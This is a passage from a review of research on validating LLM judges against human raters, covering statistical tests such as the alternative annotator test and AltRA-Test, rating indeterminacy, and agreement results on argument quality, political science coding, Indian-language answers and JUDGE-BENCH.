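To compare the judge and a person against the same target, Mukherjee and colleagues hold out one of three people and score both that person and the judge against the mean of the other two. They report the results as angles, which correspond to correlations of about 0.49 for the judges and 0.55 for the held-out person. The judges reach 88% of the human level, the same share as when the target is a single rater. The share doesn't change because averaging two raters makes the target less noisy, which raises both correlations by the same factor.

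The judges reached 58% on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations, the two criteria that the researchers call subjective. That label is doubtful for hallucinations, since whether an answer invents facts doesn't depend on taste.

### Can a judge replace a person?

A relative figure doesn't settle how close to the human level is close enough, or whether a difference is just luck. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the matched comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three people and, according to their experiments, often only 50 to 100 items. For labels, it works as follows:

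1. Hold out one person.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the LLM, and the share who gave the same label as the held-out person.
3. Count how often the LLM's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the LLM's. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the LLM's frequency is significantly higher than the person's frequency minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using an LLM.
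5. Do the same for every other person, and correct for having run several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three people label a post "toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic", and the LLM labels it "toxic". When the test holds out the third person, the LLM matches both of the others and that person matches neither, so the LLM wins the item. When the test holds out the first person, the LLM and that person each match one of the remaining two, which is a tie. For ratings on a numerical scale, the test measures distance from the other people's ratings instead of counting matching labels.

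To rank judges, Calderon and colleagues average the LLM's frequency from step 3 over all held-out people. They prove that a judge gets the highest possible score, 1, if it always gives the majority label, or the mean rating on a numerical scale. The measure therefore rewards agreement with the consensus. On an objective task where most raters are wrong, a judge that gives the right answer ranks below one that repeats their mistake.

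They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. Raw agreement alone was a poor guide to whether a model passed. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o matched the majority label on 38% of items when it sorted word associations into sixteen types, and it passed. When it compared pairs of chatbot conversations, it matched the majority on 68% and failed, even though the allowance was twice as large. Raw agreement is bound to be lower with sixteen options, but people also agreed much less about the word associations (a κ of 0.26, against 0.49 for the conversations), so an LLM had a lower standard to meet.

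Calderon and colleagues set the allowance, ε, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. If the judge is right 80% of the time, as before, and three experts are right 98% of the time, each expert's frequency in step 3 exceeds the judge's by about 0.17. This is less than 0.2, so the judge would pass on a large enough dataset (around a thousand items), even though it makes ten times as many errors as an expert. That allowance may be sensible for a cheap first pass through the data, but it would be misleading to call the judge as good as an expert.

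### A margin that depends on human agreement

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each and computes Krippendorff's α. It then replaces one rating of each item with the LLM's and computes α again. The LLM passes if, at the 5% significance level, the replacement increases disagreement (1 − α) by less than 10%. Unlike the earlier test, this one doesn't require the same people to rate every item, a condition that 11 of the team's 20 datasets didn't meet.

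How demanding this is depends strongly on the task. Replacing one of three raters changes two of the three pairs whose average roughly gives the group's α. If *a* is the α among people and *h* is the α between the judge and a person, the condition is roughly

(a + 2h) / 3 > a − 0.1 × (1 − a)

or h > a − 0.15 × (1 − a). Sampling error makes the real requirement somewhat stricter.

| α among people | α that the judge needs with a person | Share of the human level |
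|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.885 | 98% |

The judge that is right 80% of the time would easily pass if the people it was compared with were also right 80% of the time. If they were right 98% of the time, it would clearly fail, because it would need an α of about 0.91 and have only 0.58, assuming equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels. The older test with the allowance for experts would eventually pass it in that case. On the argument corpus, a judge would need an α of 0.31. PaLM 2's estimated 0.34 is just above that, and GPT-3.5's 0.20 is far below it.

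When people hardly agree at all, even a judge that answers at random can meet the requirement. According to the formula, this happens once α among people drops below about 0.13. In the researchers' simulations, a random judge never passed the test when human α was above 0.1 but began to pass below that. They recommend the test only where human α is at least 0.2.

They ran the test on 18 models, each on the datasets it could process. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. High agreement among human annotators (α) did not guarantee a pass. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, where α was 0.72, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where it was 0.90.

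One dataset, of small photographs with known labels, allowed a check against the truth. People identify the photographs correctly 94% of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test identifies the better rater on an objective task with careful human labels. The result can't show the same for tasks where people share a misconception, because the test uses no information beyond their ratings.

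### When one person would accept several ratings

A person's rating may not capture their whole judgment, although everything so far assumes that it does. Someone who has to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" may think either answer is reasonable, depending on how they read the post or the instructions. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Unlike disagreement between people, it can arise with a single rater.

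When raters must choose one answer, their ratings don't show whether they would also have accepted another. For example, a hundred people might split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic" on each of two posts. For the first post, fifty people are sure it is toxic and fifty are sure it isn't. For the second, all hundred find both labels acceptable and pick one at random. The recorded ratings look the same, but half of the people would accept "toxic" for the first post and everybody would for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single answers determine what people would accept only if the task tells raters what to do when several options seem right, for instance by offering a "maybe".

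Asking for a single answer when more than one label is acceptable distorts the comparison between a judge and people. If a judge labels every borderline post "toxic" and people label those posts "not toxic", they will disagree on all of them despite interpreting the posts the same way. A judge could also match people's single answers and still differ from them about which labels are acceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore suggest asking raters and judges to select every option they consider reasonable. Researchers then calculate the mean squared difference between the share of people who selected each option for an item and the probability that the judge selects it. Whoever uses the judge can decide separately how to treat doubtful cases. For example, a moderator might remove every post for which at least a third of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label.

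They tested whether the method matters on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. In each task, they picked the judge that scored best on a given measure of agreement and checked how well it did at a practical job, such as filtering content or estimating how common a property is. Judges chosen by standard validation with single answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the new measure. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on a toxicity task and Mistral Small second to last. But Mistral Small was the best of the eight at deciding which posts to filter, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

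These figures rest partly on simulation. The existing datasets contain only people's single answers, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They varied this rate over the wide range they measured in the judges themselves. On the fluency of summaries, for example, the equivalent rate ran from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. The size of the loss depends on the true rate for people, which nobody has measured on these tasks, and 31% is the worst case. The researchers did directly observe that judges differ widely in how they resolve doubt, so it is unlikely that all of them resolve it as people do.

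For researchers who already have a dataset of single answers, the paper recommends collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In its experiments, a hundred items rated both ways worked nearly as well as complete data. Without new ratings, the best option is to compare the whole distribution of people's answers with the judge's. Elangovan and colleagues had also proposed comparing distributions, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, but Guerdan and colleagues found this unreliable because it still relies on single answers. They had more success with a related measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed so that a judge is penalized most for giving little probability to answers that many people chose.

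None of this matters much when the instructions leave only one defensible answer, as when a rater must say whether a program's output equals 12. Single-answer agreement is therefore a better guide to a judge's quality on well-specified objective tasks than on subjective ones. A gap in agreement between the two kinds of task may partly reflect how judges and people choose an answer when they are unsure.

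## How well do LLM judges rate arguments now?

Newer LLM judges agree with people about arguments roughly as well as people agree with one another, which still isn't very well. Most of the evidence comes from four studies that followed the 2024 experiment. *ConQRet* returned to the Dagstuhl corpus with a newer model and a different prompt. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models rate debate speeches. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) had 12 models compare short arguments in pairs and built rankings from their choices. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a method for generating text, but it also compared a judge's choices between persuasive arguments with those of 288 people.

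| Study | Material and raters | People with each other | Judge with people | Target for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ConQRet* | Dagstuhl arguments, three experts | α of 0.44 for overall quality | α of 0.48 (GPT-4o) | The experts' ratings |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | 631 speeches, 15 crowd workers each | Weighted κ, shown in a chart | Above the human κ for some models | One person at a time, and the mean of all 15 |
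| Ocampo and colleagues | 13,952 pairs of arguments, one crowd worker per pair | Unknown | 52.9% of choices (Llama-3.3-70B) | That worker's choice, and scores based on all choices |
| Bamberger and colleagues | 50 pairs of arguments, about 58 people per pair | 56.0% of choices, α of 0.118 | 72.0% of choices (GPT-5-mini) | The majority's choice |

The figures for judges can't be compared directly with one another, because both the measures and the targets differ.

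### Choosing the more persuasive argument

In Bamberger and colleagues' test, the same language model wrote all the arguments, and all of them supported a ban on single-use plastics. Participants read two at a time and picked the more persuasive one. Any two people made the same choice 56.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the low agreement, because 94% of the people recruited chose correctly on both of two test pairs in which one argument had been deliberately spoiled, and the analysis excludes the rest. People evidently agree when one argument is plainly worse but often disagree when the two are similar.

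Legal training doesn't seem to change this much. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side of a court case would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (κ = 0.116). With so few pairs, this result is compatible with a true agreement rate of 50%. The cases were hard ones that had divided appeal judges.

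GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority of participants on 72.0% of the 50 plastics pairs. The average participant agreed with the majority 65.2% of the time, about seven percentage points less. The 56.0% agreement between individual participants is not a fair comparison, because a majority is easier to match than one rater. GPT-5-mini's lead over the average participant amounts to three or four pairs, and the margin of error on its figure is about twelve points either way.

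One can also estimate how often the judge would match a single person. If it sides with the majority on 72% of pairs and the majority contains 65.2% of people on average, the result is

0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 ≈ 0.57

The true figure is probably a point or two higher, because the judge did somewhat better on pairs where people agreed more. Either way, it is close to the 56.0% rate at which people agree with each other. Even a judge that always picked the majority's favorite would match a single person only 65.2% of the time, so a much stronger model couldn't score much higher on this measure.

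Bamberger and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5-mini did at least as well as the held-out person 84.1% of the time in Calderon and colleagues' leave-one-out comparison. But this figure includes ties, which occur whenever the judge and that person choose the same one of the two arguments. A judge that chose at random would therefore score about 67%, and another participant in the judge's place would score about 78%. GPT-5-mini still did better than both, but its lead over another participant was only about six percentage points.

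Large gaps in the judge's ranking were also no clearer to human readers than small ones. Before the human study, GPT-5-mini had ranked 5,000 arguments, and the researchers chose pairs that were close together, moderately far apart or far apart in that ranking. People agreed 58.4% of the time on the closest pairs and 58.3% on the most distant ones.

### Ranking speeches and scoring them

The debate speeches are much longer, averaging about 614 words, and far more varied. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them. The others came from automatic systems, including IBM's Project Debater and GPT-2, an early language model. Crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each speech was a good opening speech for its side.

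Sternlicht and colleagues first tested whether LLMs agree with human raters as well as human raters agree with each other. They took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one member of each pair with an LLM, and measured its agreement with the remaining person using weighted κ, which penalizes large differences in score more than small ones. Several models matched the human level of agreement, and Qwen-2.5-72B exceeded it. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters consistently did worse.

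Some of the κ results are odd, such as the small Qwen-2.5-7B appearing to outperform GPT-4o. The researchers therefore also correlated each judge's scores with the mean of the 15 human ratings, which is a much less noisy target. Even if two raters correlated at only 0.3, the Spearman–Brown formula would put the reliability of a 15-person mean at 0.87. On this measure, larger models generally did better, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still did poorly. Asking for a justification before the score slightly helped most of the larger models.

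Weighted κ and rank correlation disagree partly because strong judges give lower scores than people do, which lowers κ but doesn't affect rank correlation if the order stays the same. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human debaters' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Its ordering was still similar to the human one. Across the eight sources of speeches, the average scores from five strong judges correlated with people's averages at 0.85 to 0.92.

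A judge like this is more useful for comparing two speeches than for deciding whether one deserves a 3. Its low scores aren't necessarily mistakes. GPT-2's speeches may be fluent but poorly argued, and the crowd workers may have been generous or the judges harsh. The scores are for how good a speech is overall, so there is no correct answer to check them against.

### The Dagstuhl corpus again

The 2024 study asked its models about one argument and one dimension at a time. *ConQRet* compares this with a prompt that has the judge rate one argument on all fifteen dimensions in a single answer. It calls this prompt "listwise", although the judge doesn't see several arguments side by side.

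With GPT-3.5, a single prompt of this kind gave an α of 0.16 with the experts on overall quality. The order in which the prompt listed the dimensions made a substantial difference, so the researchers ran three different orders and averaged the ratings. This raised α to 0.35. GPT-4o reached 0.48 with the same procedure, slightly above the 0.43 between crowd workers and experts. Averaging over prompts therefore helped GPT-3.5 more than replacing it with a newer model did. (The 0.02 that GPT-3.5 had scored with separate prompts may not be comparable, because it covers only arguments on which the experts were unanimous.)

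GPT-4o was probably not scored against a single expert, so its 0.48 isn't directly comparable to the 0.44 among the experts. On appropriateness, GPT-4o reached 0.56, although the experts' α was only 0.17. If we treat α as a correlation, as before, even a perfect judge couldn't exceed √0.17, or about 0.41, against one expert. The researchers must have combined the experts' ratings in some way or left out contested arguments. If they used the mean of all three, an equally reliable fourth expert would reach about 0.56 on overall quality. GPT-4o's 0.48 would then be good, but only 86% of the human level.

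### A κ of 0.49 that means less than it seems

Ocampo and colleagues used 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. For each pair, a crowd worker had said which argument was logically, rhetorically or dialectically better, or that they were tied. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each argument with the Bradley–Terry model, in which argument *i* beats argument *j* with probability

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

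where γ is an argument's strength. They did the same with each LLM's choices and compared the two sets of scores.

The best judge, Llama-3.3-70B with three worked examples in its prompt, matched the crowd workers on 52.9% of pairs, while always answering "A" would have matched them on about 47%. These percentages are easier to interpret than the judge's reported κ of 0.493, which would normally count as moderate agreement. Random guessing scored 0.286 in the same table, and always answering "A" scored between 0.41 and 0.44. Under the usual definition of Cohen's κ, random guessing should score about zero and a constant answer exactly zero.

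A conventional κ can be estimated from these figures. People chose A in about 47% of comparisons, B in about 40%, and a tie in the other 13%. If Llama gave the three answers in the same proportions, it would agree with people on about 40% of pairs by chance, and κ would be about 0.22.

The correlations between the two sets of scores are more informative, because each argument's score draws on about 22 comparisons. Llama's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.473 (Pearson), 0.477 (Spearman) and 0.327 (Kendall, which is usually lower than the other two). Always answering "A" gave a correlation of at most 0.12. Llama's scores clearly reflect something about what people prefer, but nobody can tell how close Llama came to the human level, because only one worker judged each pair.

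### Taste and checkable parts

Some parts of argument quality, such as emotional appeal, credibility and effectiveness, depend on the audience because readers respond differently. Others are questions with a correct answer, such as whether a premise is true, whether a cited source supports it, or whether a text argues for its assigned side. Most of the Dagstuhl dimensions fall in between. For instance, whether the premises are sufficient depends both on what they establish and on how much support a reader demands.

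There is only weak evidence that LLM judges agree with people more about logic than about rhetoric, as we would expect if they did better on the parts of an argument that are easier to check. On the Dagstuhl corpus, GPT-4o's α averages 0.51 over the three sub-dimensions of cogency, 0.48 over the five of effectiveness and 0.47 over the three of reasonableness. In the ranking study, Llama's Pearson correlation with people was 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic.

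Neither result comes from a good test, though. In their simplest prompt, Ocampo and colleagues just asked which argument was "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger, and they acknowledge that they didn't tell the model to ignore the other qualities. A model or a crowd worker may have picked the better argument overall each time. The human ratings also reflect how acceptable a premise seemed to a reader, so a judge could score lower for noticing that a plausible premise was false.

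Crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.18 on local sufficiency and −0.17 on global sufficiency, while GPT-4o's was 0.57 and 0.53. Untrained readers may lack the skill to judge whether an argument's premises are enough, while the model may have been able to do so by applying the experts' definitions. The global sufficiency result deserves less weight because most arguments score low on that dimension.

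The 2025 Touché debate competition comes closer to a real test. Systems had to answer a simulated opponent using arguments retrieved from a database. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) analyzed how six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged such answers. The organizers (Touché, 2025) labeled each response as passing or failing on four dimensions adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. The table assumes that the organizers' baseline judge passed every response, since it never failed one that deserved to pass.

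| Dimension | Question | Responses that pass | Share of each judge's approvals that are correct | Judges' F1 | F1 from approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Does it contain an argument, and at most one of each type? | 57% | 43–59% | 0.29–0.71 | 0.73 |
| Quality | Is it grounded in the retrieved arguments? | 24% | 15–18% | 0.21–0.29 | 0.38 |
| Relation | Does it fit the conversation? | 78% | 81–85% | 0.88–0.90 | 0.87 |
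| Manner | Is it clear and precise? | 52% | 51–52% | 0.66–0.68 | 0.68 |

F1 combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of passing responses that the judge approves. It is high on Relation mostly because most responses pass. On Quality, the dimension that includes factual support, the judges did worse than if they had approved every response. A response they approved was less likely to be grounded than one picked at random.

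Yet the judges' scores generally correlated with one another at between 0.65 and 0.91 on Quantity, Quality and Relation, and the two Claude models agreed especially closely. In the ranking study, Qwen-2.5-72B's scores also correlated with Llama's at about 0.83, but with people's at only 0.46. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right, particularly if they come from the same developer.

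The Quality result doesn't show that the models can't check whether a reply is supported by the retrieved arguments it was supposed to use, because the published judge prompt contains the issue, the argument and the reply, but not those retrieved arguments. The judges may also have understood "quality" more broadly than the organizers did. But missing evidence can't explain every error. In one exchange, the simulated user argued that the Earth is round, and the system, which should have disagreed, supplied more evidence for this. The official annotators failed the response on all four dimensions for this reason, while all six LLM judges passed it on all four.

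*ConQRet* tested judges that did have the evidence. Its benchmark pairs arguments from ProCon.org, a debate website, with the web pages they cite. The researchers replaced up to 70% of the documents retrieved for an argument with irrelevant ones, which reduced the true share of relevant documents from 0.51 to 0.04. When a judge gave all the documents a single relevance score, that score fell only from 0.92 to 0.82. When the judge had to assess each document separately, its estimate fell from 0.55 to 0.06, close to the true share both before and after the replacement.

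GPT-4o's ratings of arguments were also closer to people's when it checked the evidence. On this benchmark, its agreement with human annotators (α) was 0.18 when it rated only quality and 0.43 when it also assessed each document's relevance and how well the argument was supported.

The judges had more trouble detecting small differences in accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite sentences in expert-written arguments to contradict the sources. The arguments averaged 32 sentences. Judges gave lower scores for support when 5 sentences were false, and lower still when 20 were. When the researchers added versions with 2 and 10 false sentences, the judges could no longer reliably tell the versions apart.

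## Do judges agree with people more where people agree with each other?

In absolute terms, LLM judges agree with people more on tasks where people agree more with each other, as expected. But two recent studies found opposite patterns when they measured judges' agreement with people as a share of people's agreement with each other. Both studies tested the same judges on different tasks, which the 2024 argument experiment did not do.

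### Fourteen coding tasks

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies that sort texts into categories. The questions include whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, whether a World Bank loan condition concerns fiscal policy, and whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive rhetoric. For each question, 13 models and three people labeled the same 100 texts using the same codebook, a set of written instructions for labeling. The models range from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The three people were the researchers themselves, doctoral students trained in political science. They did not practice on the tasks or discuss difficult texts.

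Agreement among people (α) ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The researchers split the tasks at 0.4, which put seven on each side.

| | Human α above 0.4 | Human α below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other (α) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with people (α), without Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Share of the human level | 77–105% | 104–157% |
| Corrected for rater noise | 0.60–0.82 | 0.55–0.83 |

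The first two rows come from the paper, and the other two follow from them. Every model except Mistral 7B agreed with people more on the first group of tasks. But relative to human agreement, the models did better on the second group, where even the weakest agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The last row divides the models' α by the square root of the human α, to estimate how well a judge tracks the judgments that raters share. The range is almost the same for both groups. A judge with a ratio of 0.7 on both would have an α of about 0.55 on the first group and 0.37 on the second, close to the middle of each reported range. The lower agreement on the second group therefore seems to come from noisier human labels, with little change in how well the judges perform. The estimate is rough, because it treats α as a correlation and uses averages over seven tasks.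 It also can't be made for emotive rhetoric alone, because human α was below zero on that task.

Some tasks had low α because positive labels were rare, even though people usually agreed. Two coders gave the same answer 89% of the time on whether a video description portrays Western dysfunction and 88% of the time on fiscal policy, but α was 0.39 for the first task and 0.73 for the second. Few of the video descriptions count as portraying dysfunction, and rare labels lower α. Three of the seven tasks in the lower group have fewer than 14% positive labels, and people gave the same answer on at least 85% of comparisons in each.

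The instructions were also very short. GPT-5.5 drafted each codebook from the published article, using at most ten words for the definition and ten for each rule, and the researchers corrected the drafts. Coders using the resulting definition of emotive rhetoric had to decide, for example, whether praising a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for local health services was emotive. Two coders agreed on only 53% of the speeches.

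Nakamura and colleagues conclude from these results that there is little reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone. This conclusion is too general because, as they acknowledge, they compared the models with untrained coders. If a trained team reached an α of 0.9, a judge with a skill of 0.7 would agree with the team's members at about 0.66, or 74% of the human level.

However, agreement between coders in published research is often well below 0.9. The researchers repeated the exercise using the original instructions from two more studies, one on whether manifesto sentences concern economic or social policy and one on nostalgia in manifestos. The original coders' α was 0.45 in the first study and 0.56 in the second, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them at about 0.44 and 0.54.

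Two smaller results on text coding are similar. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) had people and models record how research papers describe their human annotators. People agreed on 79.2% of the labels (α = 0.585), and the best of six models reached 79.9%. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of car advertisements, a model agreed with people at κ = 0.682, and people agreed with each other at κ = 0.641. The model's small lead may not mean much, because the human figure covers only the 108 items that two people both labeled, while the model relabeled all 1,301.

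### Texts that divide people

Nakamura and colleagues also compared texts within each task. They held out one of the three coders, checked whether the other two agreed on a text, and compared each model's label with the held-out coder's.

| | Other two coders agree | Other two coders disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Models match the held-out coder, tasks with α above 0.4 | 89% | 66% |
| Models match the held-out coder, tasks with α below 0.4 | 81% | 65% |

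The rating used to score the model is not used to sort the texts, so if all texts were equally hard and coders made independent errors, there would be little or no drop between the two columns. The drop of 16 to 23 points therefore means that some texts are harder for both people and models.

Because there are only two possible labels, the held-out coder's label is always the majority label when the other two coders disagree. The right-hand column therefore also shows how often the models matched the majority on a split text. They did so about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

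The models also disagreed with each other more often on texts where people disagreed. Two models picked at random gave different labels to roughly 8% of the texts on which all three people agreed, and to about 25% of the texts on which they disagreed.

Experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists who work on the topics labeled 20 texts for one of two tasks, climate security and fiscal policy. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, as did the three researchers. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers only 66% of the time even on the first half, so inattention or lack of skill can produce low agreement on texts that careful readers find clear.

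This is fairly good evidence, at the level of single texts, for the assumption that whatever divides people also makes a task hard for a model. But "hard" may be the wrong word for some of these texts, because neither label is a mistake if the codebook leaves the case open.

### The effect of clearer instructions

One experiment raised agreement between human coders without changing the texts. Three coders labeled whether advice given to American leaders during Cold War crises concerned the adversary's domestic politics or military matters. Their agreement, measured by α, was about 0.27. One of the researchers then wrote a fuller codebook with clearer definitions, worked examples and a rule for texts that mix both subjects. When the coders labeled the texts again, α rose to about 0.64.

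Most of the recent models also agreed with people more than before, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

The coders had seen the texts before, and one of them had written the new rules, so familiarity may explain part of their improvement. But crowd workers randomly assigned to one of the two codebooks also did better with the clearer one.

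The rise in the judges' agreement with people is hard to interpret. When human α goes from 0.27 to 0.64, a judge's agreement with people should rise by about half even if its skill stays the same, because √(0.64/0.27) is 1.54. After correction for noise, the models that reached 0.54 to 0.64 score about 0.68 to 0.80, which is within the range for the other tasks. Clearer rules evidently gave the judges more consistent human ratings to match, but may not have made them better at reading the texts.

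### The same judges on three rubrics

Mukherjee and colleagues studied 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, keeping the answers, judges and raters the same and changing only the rubric, or scoring criterion. The five judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rater decides | Whether the answer meets the task's verifiable requirements | Whether it is grammatical and natural to a native speaker | Whether it contains unsupported content |
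| People with each other (correlation) | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Judges with each other | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| Judge with a person | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| Share of the human level | 88% | 58% | 66% |
| Corrected for rater noise | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Here the judges' agreement with people is highest on the rubric with a checkable answer, both in absolute terms and as a share of the human level. With weighted κ instead of correlation, that share is lower on all three rubrics, at 73%, 52% and 56%, but the rubrics rank in the same order. The shares are probably lower partly because the judges' scores were more bunched together than people's.

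The last row of the table is not in the paper. Its values are 0.418, 0.207 and 0.239 divided by the square roots of 0.474, 0.357 and 0.364, respectively. As before, this assumes that the raters are equally reliable and that each rater's idiosyncrasies are independent of the other raters and the judge.

Under these assumptions, less noisy human ratings explain only a small part of why the judges did better on task quality. If a judge were as skilled on task quality as it was on hallucinations (0.40), it would correlate with a person at about 0.28, well below the actual 0.42. The pattern also holds in all three subject areas (health, finance and everyday life), where the same correction gives 0.57 to 0.62 for task quality and 0.30 to 0.41 for the other two rubrics.

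It is less clear that objectivity is the reason. Only one of the three rubrics is labeled objective, so anything else that sets it apart could explain the result. And if the hallucination rubric also counts as objective, the judges did well on one objective rubric and poorly on the other. The judges were instructed not to browse the web, so they had to recognize invented details from general knowledge alone.

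Task quality, the easiest rubric to check, was also the one people agreed on most in all three subject areas. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a measure of how many separate ways human raters disagree, which distinguishes task quality from the other rubrics before any model judges anything. But they acknowledge that simply measuring how much people agree with each other predicts the judges' results about as well.

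Part of the gap on the other two rubrics comes from the individual judges' own noise. When the researchers averaged the scores of all five judges and compared them with the mean of two people, the correlations were as follows. (The paper gives them as angles.)

| | One judge | Five judges averaged | One held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
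| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The judges' average score agrees with people more than a single person does on task quality, and comes fairly close to a single person on the other rubrics. This comparison favors the judges, because it averages five of them against one person. The researchers also estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never quite close the remaining gap, which suggests the judges share some of their errors.

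### Health advice in three languages

Mukherjee and colleagues found much lower agreement on a second collection of answers, to community health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Fourteen judges scored the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. On average, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.093 with the human ratings and 0.180 with another judge's scores. When the task was to pick the better of two answers, κ was 0.128 between judges and people, and 0.445 between judges.

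Nobody knows how well people agreed with each other on this material, because the published data merge the fifteen raters into one pool without saying who rated what. The raters may have been so inconsistent that no judge could have matched them, or they may have agreed on things that the judges missed. The κ of 0.445 shows only that the judges had fairly consistent preferences of their own.

The researchers favor the second explanation and illustrate it with hand-picked examples. In one, a user asks how to complain about a local health center that demands money. The researchers say the judges rewarded detailed instructions for filing the complaint, while people also wanted the answer to recognize that the user depends on the center and might fear retaliation. Raters can reasonably care about this, but judges given a rubric called "completeness" have no instruction to look for it.

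Showing a judge human-rated examples helped a little. A version of Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model built for Indian languages, reached a correlation of 0.184 with three examples in its prompt, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without examples.

Accuracy is the most factual of the four rubrics, but the judges did about as poorly on it as on helpfulness and completeness. The instructions were to rate whether the information seemed trustworthy given general knowledge, so the ratings record an impression of accuracy rather than a check of the facts.

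### The wider range of tasks in JUDGE-BENCH

An earlier survey covers far more kinds of judgment. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, collected 20 datasets with human ratings under the name JUDGE-BENCH and ran 11 models on them. The table shows GPT-4o's results on datasets with a known human α, using κ for categorical ratings and a rank correlation, ρ, for ratings on a scale.

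| What the judge rates | Human α | GPT-4o with people |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of reasoning in logic problems | 1.00 | κ = 0.42 |
| Plausibility of a reply in a written dialogue | 0.59 | ρ = 0.69 |
| Plausibility of a reply in a phone call | 0.57 | ρ = 0.66 |
| English–German translation | 0.50 | ρ = 0.63 |
| Factual consistency of short summaries | 0.49 | κ = 0.72 |
| Quality of recipes | 0.41 | ρ = 0.78 |
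| Chat replies by speakers with an assigned persona | 0.33 | ρ = 0.22 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 0.14 | κ = −0.24 |
| Quality of news summaries | 0.11 | ρ = 0.59 |
| Chinese–English translation | 0.09 | ρ = 0.54 |
| Chat replies based on given facts | 0.08 | ρ = 0.26 |

GPT-4o tends to agree with people more on datasets with higher human α. Among the eight datasets with ratings on a scale, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.71, though eight datasets are too few to estimate it well.

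The first row is the clearest exception. The task is to judge whether a piece of reasoning in propositional logic is sound, which has a definite answer. The human labels agree perfectly, which is unusual, and the annotators may have settled their differences before publishing them. Yet GPT-4o reached a κ of only 0.42. Among the other models that nearly always gave a usable answer, Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.40 and the rest scored 0.22 or less. The standard prompt asked for an answer without an explanation, which is a severe restriction on a logic task.

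Safety ratings are a different kind of exception, because people agreed little with each other and the models agreed with them less than chance would predict. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame the models' safety training, which makes them refuse to answer. But they replaced refusals with random labels, which should bring κ toward zero, not below it. A consistently negative κ may mean that models and people understood the labels differently. Mukherjee and colleagues left out one set of comparisons because GPT-4's κ with each of three people was about −0.19, and they suspected that someone had swapped the labels "A" and "B".

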